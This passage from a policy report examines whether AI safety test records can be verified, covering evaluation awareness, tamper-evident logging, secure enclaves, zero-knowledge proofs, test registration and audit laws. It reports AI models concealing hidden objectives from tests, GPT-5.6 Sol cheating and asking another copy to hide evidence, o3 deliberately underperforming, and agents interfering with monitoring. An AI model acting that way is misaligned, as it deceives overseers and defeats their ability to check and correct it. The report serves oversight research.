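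A full record can establish what a model did in a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments are starting to rely on such tests for claims the tests cannot support. A model that suppresses a hidden objective whenever anyone tests it could produce the same transcripts as a model with no such objective, and then no number of transcripts would show which is which. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objectives, that it will resist the early steps towards loss of control, or that its catastrophic capabilities are limited.

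They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent testers have. They judge that testers cannot close SB 53's gap with the tools they now use at scale, but that better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

The logic is sound if the model's concealment is perfect. If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in one test out of ten, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty independent tests, and a clean record would be good evidence that a model had no such objective. But the tests may well not be independent, because a model that recognizes one artificial scenario as a test will probably recognize others like it. Nobody knows how often such a model would reveal its objective, either.

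METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had caught this, since it suggested they would also catch worse behaviour. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to evade detection. However carefully the company kept its records, a clean transcript from that later model could mean either that it had behaved well or that it had hidden its misbehaviour. METR thought traditional testing before release could not settle the question without deep access to internal systems.

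Seth and Sankarapu's legal claims are weaker. SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework and published statements, but doesn't require it to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies a statute from what an outsider can verify, and say they are interested only in verification, but "demands" in their title still overstates what California requires. They also list civil penalties among the provisions California dropped between the vetoed 2024 bill and SB 53, although SB 53 includes them.

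The argument is more useful when applied to particular statements that a developer might have to make or defend.

| Statement by a developer | Can behavioural tests support it? | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran the tests our framework promises, on this version" | Yes, with a complete record | The developer tested a different configuration |
| "The model succeeded in 18% of completed runs" | Yes | Miscounted or excluded runs |
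| "The model can carry out this kind of attack" | Yes; one genuine success may be enough | The model cheated, or a tester helped it |
| "The model cannot carry out this kind of attack" | Partly | Better tools, more attempts or a larger budget |
| "The model has no hidden objectives and does not deceive us" | No, though a test can prove it false | The model behaves differently outside tests |

Regulators can therefore enforce many requirements using test records alone, including that a company follow its framework and report its results correctly. They can also object when a company states the last claim in the table as a fact. A record can support the statement "We found no sign of hidden objectives in these tests," and a careful lawyer would probably insist on that wording anyway.

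Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside the model. In one experiment they cite, probes (simple programs that read a model's internal activity) caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The probes needed access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside testers don't have under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

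### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. It becomes a problem for regulators when it changes the model's behavior. A model might behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. It might also underperform on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

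*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve models had a substantial ability to spot tests. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

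The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, a question a model in the middle of a task may never consider. The result also depends partly on whose transcripts stand for real use. Every model judged those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, and the researchers had to correct for such differences. The experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Other experiments the researchers cite suggest that they do, since altering the internal signals associated with awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

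In the imaginary cyber evaluation, suppose the company correctly reports 72 successes in 355 completed runs, or 20.3%, but in 60 of the other completed runs the model noticed that the network had no ordinary users, guessed that it was in a test, and deliberately failed. Its true success rate would be about 37%, but an inspector who recalculated the score would get 20.3%, even from a complete and accurate record. Software in some diesel cars misled regulators in a similar way by detecting emissions tests.

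The record can at least preserve clues that a model recognised a test, above all the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being in a test in under 1% of cases, yet their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. The International Network's guide asks evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses and discuss how it might affect the result, and warns that a model may be aware without saying so. A low count of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the result is sound.

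### The standards being written

Several bodies are drafting standards that could make parts of this routine. The most relevant to test records is AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on automated tests of language models and agents. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives the draft's aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility. The International Network's guide builds on the draft and refers readers to it for tests of agents.

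NIST's AI 300-1 provides templates for public documentation, so it is closer to a standard for system cards. The first public draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is voluntary, and NIST plans to pass it to a private-sector committee as a proposal for an international standard. The evaluation section is optional in the basic template and recommended in a more detailed default version. A developer that completes the section would describe its evaluation methods and results, and could add uncertainty estimates and information about outside testers. The fields don't cover transcripts, excluded runs or abandoned settings.

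The default version requires each edition of the document to have its own identifier, which would help with system cards that change after publication. But the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training produces), leaving out components such as filters on the model's output. A developer could therefore describe configurations with very different safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as the same model. NIST left whole systems to future work because it considers documentation practices for them less mature.

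NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) deals with the earlier step of designing tests. It describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design tests that suit its own aims, for anything from a statistical model to an agent. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. The method could help a company choose better tests and record better reasons for choosing them, but it is not a template for a test record.

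European and international logging standards mainly concern systems in use. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. As Zhao notes, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, to support the Act's rules for these systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on AI system logging.

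A frontier developer could use either one's log format in its test harness, and consistent logs would be easier to search automatically. But a standard for recording events doesn't specify how many attempts a model should get or whether cheating counts as failure. Zhao similarly complains that the current drafts describe what a system should record but not which records would settle a particular claim. Pre-release tests of general-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act, Articles 53 and 55, so a harmonised standard that gave developers a presumption of conformity with those articles would have to be a separate document.

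## How logs are made tamper-evident and what that leaves unproved

A developer can make a log tamper-evident at almost no cost, using methods that date from before 2000. Anyone who holds a short number computed from the original log can detect a later edit. These methods cannot show that the log was true when the software wrote it, or that the developer logged every test. Unlogged tests are the bigger problem for a regulator, because a company that runs a test ten times and logs only the best result leaves no edit to detect.

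### Hashes, chains and trees

A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

A hash chain links the entries in a log. The software hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

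h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

H is the hash function, record_i is the i-th entry and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose a developer logs three runs of a hacking test, and someone later changes the second result from "succeeded" to "failed". The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the edit | Recalculated hash |
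|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1 failed | 4c1e | Run 1 failed | 4c1e |
| 2 | Run 2 succeeded | a97b | Run 2 failed | 03d8 |
| 3 | Run 3 crashed | 62f0 | Run 3 crashed | e51c |

The record of run 3 is the same in both versions, but its hash changes because it depends on the hash before it. If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, an inspector who recalculates the second hash gets 03d8 instead of a97b and knows that something is wrong. A more careful editor would recalculate every hash from the edit onward, making the log consistent again. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 62f0, could then detect the change. Zhao makes the same point about signed logs in general, that nobody can rule out a rewritten chain unless another party holds a checkpoint.

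Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a scheme in which the logging machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine on Friday can't forge Thursday's entries. The scheme would also stop an employee who decides a month later to change a result, but not a company that intends to deceive from the first entry.

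Checking one entry in a long chain is slow, because the inspector has to recalculate every later hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the developer gives the inspector the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The inspector hashes the record, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log with 2^20 entries, or just over a million, has 20 levels, and the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

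For the imaginary cyber evaluation with 400 runs, nine hashes would be enough to check any one transcript against the root. If the company had given the root to the EU's AI Office when testing ended, the office could later pick runs at random and confirm that each transcript was the one the company had logged. The company would still have to keep the transcripts, since nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its hash.

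The best-known use of Merkle trees for public accountability is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Anyone can check that a certificate is in a log and that a newer version of the log only adds to the older one.

A developer can also send a regulator a hash before the test results are known, which cryptographers call a commitment. Suppose that on Monday a company writes down its test plan: forty tasks, ten runs each, crashed runs excluded, no release at 20% or above. It adds a long random number, hashes the whole file and sends only the hash. The random number stops anyone from working out a short plan by hashing likely guesses, so the regulator learns nothing about the tasks before the test. Afterward, the company hands over the plan and the random number, and the regulator checks that they produce Monday's hash.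 The company therefore can't change its rule on crashes after finding out that the rule decides the outcome. A commitment could also fix in advance how to count cheating in a measurement like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A company could easily abuse this by lodging ten plans with ten different scoring rules, waiting for the results, and revealing only the plan that suits it. The regulator therefore has to count the commitments and require the company to open every one.

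### A sealed log can still be false

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a hash chain protects against. They added one to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

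Logs can also have gaps without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the message, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps from this or a similar cause, and all 19 looked complete.

Careful reading can miss many altered logs. Dai and colleagues altered copies of 115 logs in one place each and asked three AI models whether each copy or original was genuine. The model that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

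Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. The researchers recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed, and stored this record somewhere the harness could not write. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a stricter trial, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the logs existed, then caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They even caught a harness that falsely reported to both the model and the log that a failed software test had passed, because the second log held the test's own exit code.

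These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the success rates may not carry over to long tests of dangerous capabilities. A more basic problem is that the method assumes whoever runs the second log is honest. Dai and colleagues checked this by comparing 708 model calls with the copies held by the model's provider. But a frontier developer testing its own model would run both the harness and the second log, and would also be the provider, so all three copies could be missing the same entries. For the second log to count as independent, an outside body would have to run it, or at least receive its hashes during the test. Researchers have also reported AI agents interfering with monitoring, so developers should write logs somewhere the agents can't reach.

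Hashing would have helped with the 45 miscounted crashes in the cyber evaluation only if the company had hashed its raw transcripts before scoring them. If it had hashed only the scores, the hash could have shown only that no one had changed the incorrect count afterward.

### Testing inside secure hardware

All of this assumes that an inspector may eventually see the transcripts. Developers want to keep their models secret, and auditors want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that keeps both secret.

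The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test and releases a single overall score. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to those hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log. Customers who later use the model in a similar enclave can confirm that its hash matches that of the tested model. A developer therefore could not test one configuration and sell another to customers who checked.

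The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It was tested on 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave had no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs these models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times, but according to their price table, that figure fits an ordinary processor without an enclave.

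At this speed, one run of a hacking test that used a million tokens would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. But they noted that the technology did not then support several GPUs working together, and the largest models need many. They worked around this by compressing the model inside an enclave and testing the smaller version. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%. A loss like that may be tolerable in a test of quality, but it makes the model look safer than it is in a test for dangerous abilities.

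Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such systems. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false score harder to produce, but the model could leak from each extra enclave.

Only one number leaves the enclave, so nobody can read the transcripts afterwards. If the auditor's code counted crashes as failures and reported 18% instead of 20.3%, the hardware would still sign the result.

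### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace some of the trust in hardware. Such a proof shows that a calculation produced the claimed result without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then runs the model on the test questions and computes a proof for each answer. Anyone can then check on an ordinary computer that the committed model gave those answers. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined such proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on public questions.

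A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce, according to a review of the costs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which produces one token, took close to 15 minutes to prove. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proofs for models of around 30 billion parameters on one GPU and describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic built for far larger models.

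| System | Largest model | Reported speed or cost | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (hardware) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.84 tokens a second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Close to 15 minutes per pass | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16.15 billion are active for each token | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

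At Solberg's price, proofs for a million tokens would cost about $16 if the developer could split the tokens into pieces of 4,096, so money is no longer the main obstacle for a mid-sized model whose weights are public. Sable's proofs are unsuitable for a model with secret weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights and about 20,000 would reveal them completely. A test with 400 runs of 50 steps each would reach that number if every step required its own proof.

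Frontier developers mostly don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how far proof systems are from handling them. FlashProve shows that total size alone may not be the obstacle. But according to Solberg, it handles passages of 1,024 tokens and by default proves only the next token after each passage. An agent in a hacking test may work through thousands of steps and refer back to most of them, which takes computation that grows with the square of the length. None of the systems in the table has proved the result of such a test.

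Another limitation is that the proof usually covers a modified version of the model. Today's models run on floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can vary with the chip and the number of requests it is handling. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so most are applied to a whole-number stand-in for the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers don't use the stand-in and that the two diverge in long texts. Solberg's figures support this. In one comparison, the stand-in for Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time. On 1,319 maths problems, a related model, Qwen3-32B, began 92 answers in a step-by-step style, while its stand-in began 527 that way. The stand-in's scores on common benchmarks were nearly as good, but a regulator cares about behaviour in rare and dangerous situations, where nobody has compared the two.

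Song's own system checks the original arithmetic, but only at random points. With its default settings, a company could skip or replace just under half of the work in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable for a customer checking whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model. But in a safety test, the evidence may be one sentence in a long transcript, and a company could replace it and stay well below that limit. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues also check random samples, using Merkle trees, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). They report much shorter proving times on a model with 7 billion parameters.

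Song leaves the truth of tool outputs out of scope. A proof could establish that the model wrote a certain command after reading a certain error message, but not that the simulated network produced the message. A developer who wanted a low score could feed the model fake errors, and every proof would still verify.

A proof also doesn't make a test any better. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent people can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion even when the check is sound. Enclaves and proofs help only with reproduction. If a model's score on forty easy hacking tasks is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model, a perfect proof of the score doesn't make that evidence stronger.

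### The tests that nobody files

Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and a developer runs ten independent versions of the test on such a model. The chance that the model fails all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that it passes at least one is about 40%. If it does pass one, the developer files only that result. The filed record's hashes match, its transcripts are genuine and its score is correct. But the regulator believes that a dangerous model had a 5% chance of producing this result, when the real chance was about 40%.

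If the ten tests share most of their tasks, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance will be lower than 40%. But 5% is too low a starting figure for a model close to the threshold. Suppose the model in the cyber evaluation has a true success rate of 20.3%. With 355 valid runs, it would score below the 20% limit by luck about 42% of the time. A company that ran the test up to three times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one result that allowed it to release the model.

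This can happen even when testers are honest. They need trial runs to fix the harness and find good prompts, and they have to discard some of those runs. People also look harder for a fault in the harness when they dislike the result.

A company that ran ten tests and filed one can submit the same file as a company that ran only one, and applying cryptography to that file cannot reveal the other nine tests. Zhao gives a short proof that if the same records would exist whether a claim is true or false, no rule based on those records alone can reliably determine which it is.

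### Registering tests in advance

A regulator can narrow the gap by requiring developers to register tests before they run them, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. It might work like this:

1. The developer lodges a commitment to the exact model, the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the threshold.
2. The regulator records the date and issues a serial number for the test and for each planned run. It also supplies a random value that the harness must write into the first entry of the log, so the developer can't submit runs from before registration.
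3. The developer sends the latest hash to the regulator as the runs proceed.
4. By a fixed deadline, the developer accounts for every number, including runs that crashed and tests that it abandoned.

In the example above, the regulator would now see ten registrations and one result, and could demand the other nine. If those nine were failures, they would show that the company had reported only the test it passed. If the company claimed to have lost the records, the law could treat each registration number without a record as a violation in itself. An outside party has to issue the numbers, because a developer that issues its own can start again from one.

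Dai and colleagues' study shows that registration can constrain honest researchers too. They had announced that they would rely on some findings only if human reviewers agreed with an AI model's verdicts at least 80% of the time. The reviewers agreed with 26 of 33 verdicts, one too few, so the researchers dropped those findings. In another part of the study, their method wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions they had named beforehand, but only one after they read the logs and added more exceptions. They published both figures, but without registration a reader might have seen only the better one.

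Registration cannot reveal a test that the developer never registered. A company could test its model in private until it found a version of the test that the model passed, then register that version and run it again. Certificate Transparency is less vulnerable to this because major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so website owners need their certificates to be in a log. A regulator could adopt a similar rule by giving no weight to unregistered results. Developers would then have to register the tests they want to use as evidence, but they would still have no reason to register the private tests that their models failed.

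Requiring companies to register every run would close this gap only if the regulator could detect unregistered runs, and it would create paperwork for thousands of trial runs. An outside body could log all traffic to the model but might have trouble counting the tests, because company staff also use unreleased models for ordinary work all day, and a safety test can look much like any other request.

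Making rehearsals less useful may be more practical. The developer could experiment freely on its own tasks, then fix the model version and register it before an auditor supplied new tasks of the same kind. Enclaves like those of Schnabl and colleagues could keep the new tasks secret. A lucky pass in rehearsal would not carry over, so the chance of a false pass would return to about 5% if the developer got only one attempt per model. The developer could still choose weak prompts and tools. It could also make a trivial change to the model and ask for another attempt, so the regulator would need a rule for when a changed model counts as new.

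California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to register tests. A developer could promise in its safety framework to register them, but it could later drop that promise as easily as a promise to keep transcripts.

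## Who audits the records, with what access and at whose expense

An auditor who can see a company's computing records and talk to its staff has some chance of finding safety tests the company never filed. No American state yet requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois will from January 2028, but large developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The best experiment on that arrangement, at industrial plants in India, found that auditors hired this way passed most of the plants that were breaking a pollution limit.

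### What an auditor does

An audit starts with criteria, the rules the auditor will use to judge the company. In the imaginary cyber evaluation, these would include the framework's 20% limit and a definition of a completed run, which the auditor should settle before looking at the results.

The auditor then asks for documents and access. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (interviews, incident records and test outputs) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). Technical access gives the best evidence but creates the greatest risk of a leak. An auditor who saw only policies and reports could learn that the company had a rule about crashed runs, but not whether anyone followed it.

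An auditor can find a large error by reading a sample of the transcripts. The company recorded 328 failures, but 45 of them were crashes. An auditor who read 20 of the 328 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one crash, and could then search the rest for the same error message.

Sampling is much less reliable when a result is close to the limit. Suppose instead that all 400 runs were valid, the model succeeded in 80, and someone changed one success to a failure. The reported rate would drop from 20% to 19.75%, and the company could release the model. A random sample of 20 failures would include the altered run only about 6% of the time, so an auditor facing a close result should check every run.

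Rerunning some of the tests can't settle a close result, because scores vary by chance. But it can show whether the test harness works and whether the model and its safeguards match the record.

Interviews help auditors learn what the files leave out. Engineers can explain why they discarded a batch of runs, or mention an earlier version of the test that the model failed. The auditor can compare their answers with the company's use of computing power, which Brundage and colleagues include among the information auditors should see. The company would need to explain a week of heavy use with no matching test record.

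Finally, the auditor lets the company correct factual errors and issues an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its scope, its reasoning and how much confidence it offers. They also want each finding to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, for instance after the company changes the model.

### Following the framework and being safe

If the imaginary company had set its limit at 60%, an auditor who found a true success rate of 20.3% would have to conclude that the company had followed its framework, even though the model would be just as dangerous. To object, the auditor would need the authority to judge the limit itself, which means deciding how much damage such a model could do and how much risk is acceptable.

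Checking compliance is easier, but it only works if the company has promised something definite. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points to frameworks with commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company can't break a promise like that, so a vaguer framework makes an audit easier to pass.

Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to go out of date faster than audits of the organisations that build them, because people quickly discover new ways around a model's safeguards, while decision rights and reporting lines change slowly. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between one annual audit and the next. Developers already hire outside specialists to test particular capabilities, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks compliance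 with safety frameworks.

One proposal is for developers to set up internal audit teams that report to the board. Such a team could see sensitive material year-round with less risk of a leak, and could bring in outside specialists for skills it lacked. Its members would still work for the company, so this would supplement an outside audit rather than replace it.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent duty.

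NYU Stern describes the audit as a check on whether a developer follows its own framework. But the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to assess compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency, including its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who recalculated the published 18% as 20.3% would therefore have to consider whether the company had broken that ban. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in another section. Yet Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting.

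The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, subject to the security restrictions described earlier. The act doesn't expressly mention interviews or access to the model, so a developer could argue that it must hand over files but need not make its engineers available or let anyone rerun a test. The audit report must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, so readers could at least tell if the auditor had neither interviewed engineers nor rerun tests.

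The report must also:

- say whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements where appropriate;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the audit report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to tell the state directly about violations, even serious ones.

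The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in audits. A developer therefore has good reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously. The act prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits the developer from tying payment to the result, but it lets the developer hire a different auditor the following year.

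### California's voluntary system

California has started by regulating the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models and systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says that these organisations will need appropriate expertise and that the law takes effect on 1 January.

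California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so neither law is likely to produce an approved auditor in 2026.

A developer that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary system. The possible reduction in liability gives companies some reason to join, but it will appeal most to those that expect to pass. Regulators would probably learn less about the companies that most concern them than about others.

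### The federal bill's two kinds of auditor

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would subject large developers to an annual compliance audit under rules similar to Illinois's. It would give the auditor a clearer right of access than Illinois does, expressly including records, staff and systems. But the Act separates compliance from safety, and the audit would cover only compliance with the developer's framework. A misleading figure in a system card could therefore fall outside the audit unless the framework promised accurate reporting.

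For very large developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's wider handling of risk were adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would be hard to update.

The verifier would need a standard, though, and the bill's is very broad. A company's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Two competent verifiers could study the same transcripts and reach opposite conclusions because one expected the model to speed up medical research and the other didn't. The bill would require licence applicants to submit their proposed methods and measures for approval, which could reduce such disagreement.

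The reporting rules are much stronger than Illinois's. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. It would have to disclose any limits on its access. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

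Officials could obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. Both the developer and the verifier would have to keep those materials for at least five years, so a developer couldn't delete the transcripts that its verifier had relied on. For the largest companies, this would close part of the gap in American law on keeping test evidence.

Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give it a reason to raise concerns that a paying client would rather not hear. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the work without this protection, but the protection would remove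 one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

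In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen, including those that staff later discard and an annual auditor might never hear about. But evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to share their views. The value of the pledges also depends on who selects the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

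| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | What the auditor judges | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | Compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency | No audit due until 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Depends on the audit; the law registers auditors | Signed; registry still to come |
| California SB 813 | No | AI models and systems | Signed; certification due by 2028 |
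| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, for large developers | Compliance with the framework | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Yes, for very large developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Not law; no verifiers licensed |
| White House accord | No | Signatories' controls | Official appointed; no published audit known |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Depends on the developer's terms | Pledges made; no published findings known |

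### How much confidence an audit gives

Two auditors could both report that a company had "substantially complied" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an opinion is worth:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
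- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The auditor also examines risks across the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** would require the auditor to take still less for granted and to check more of the company's systems and processes directly.
- **AAL-4** would require enough evidence to rule out the possibility that the company had deceived the auditor about anything significant.

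In the cyber evaluation, an AAL-1 auditor might recalculate the score from transcripts that the company supplied. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the testers and look for signs of other tests. Neither could be certain that the harness's transcripts were accurate. At higher levels, auditors would probably need something like the independent second log described in the previous section.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Illinois doesn't specify a level, and its access rules could support anything from a thin AAL-1 audit to a fairly thorough AAL-2 one. Several contributors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. But Brundage and colleagues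 also call for a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would limit those organisations' freedom.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors report more honestly when their clients don't choose or pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. The researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, starting in 2009.

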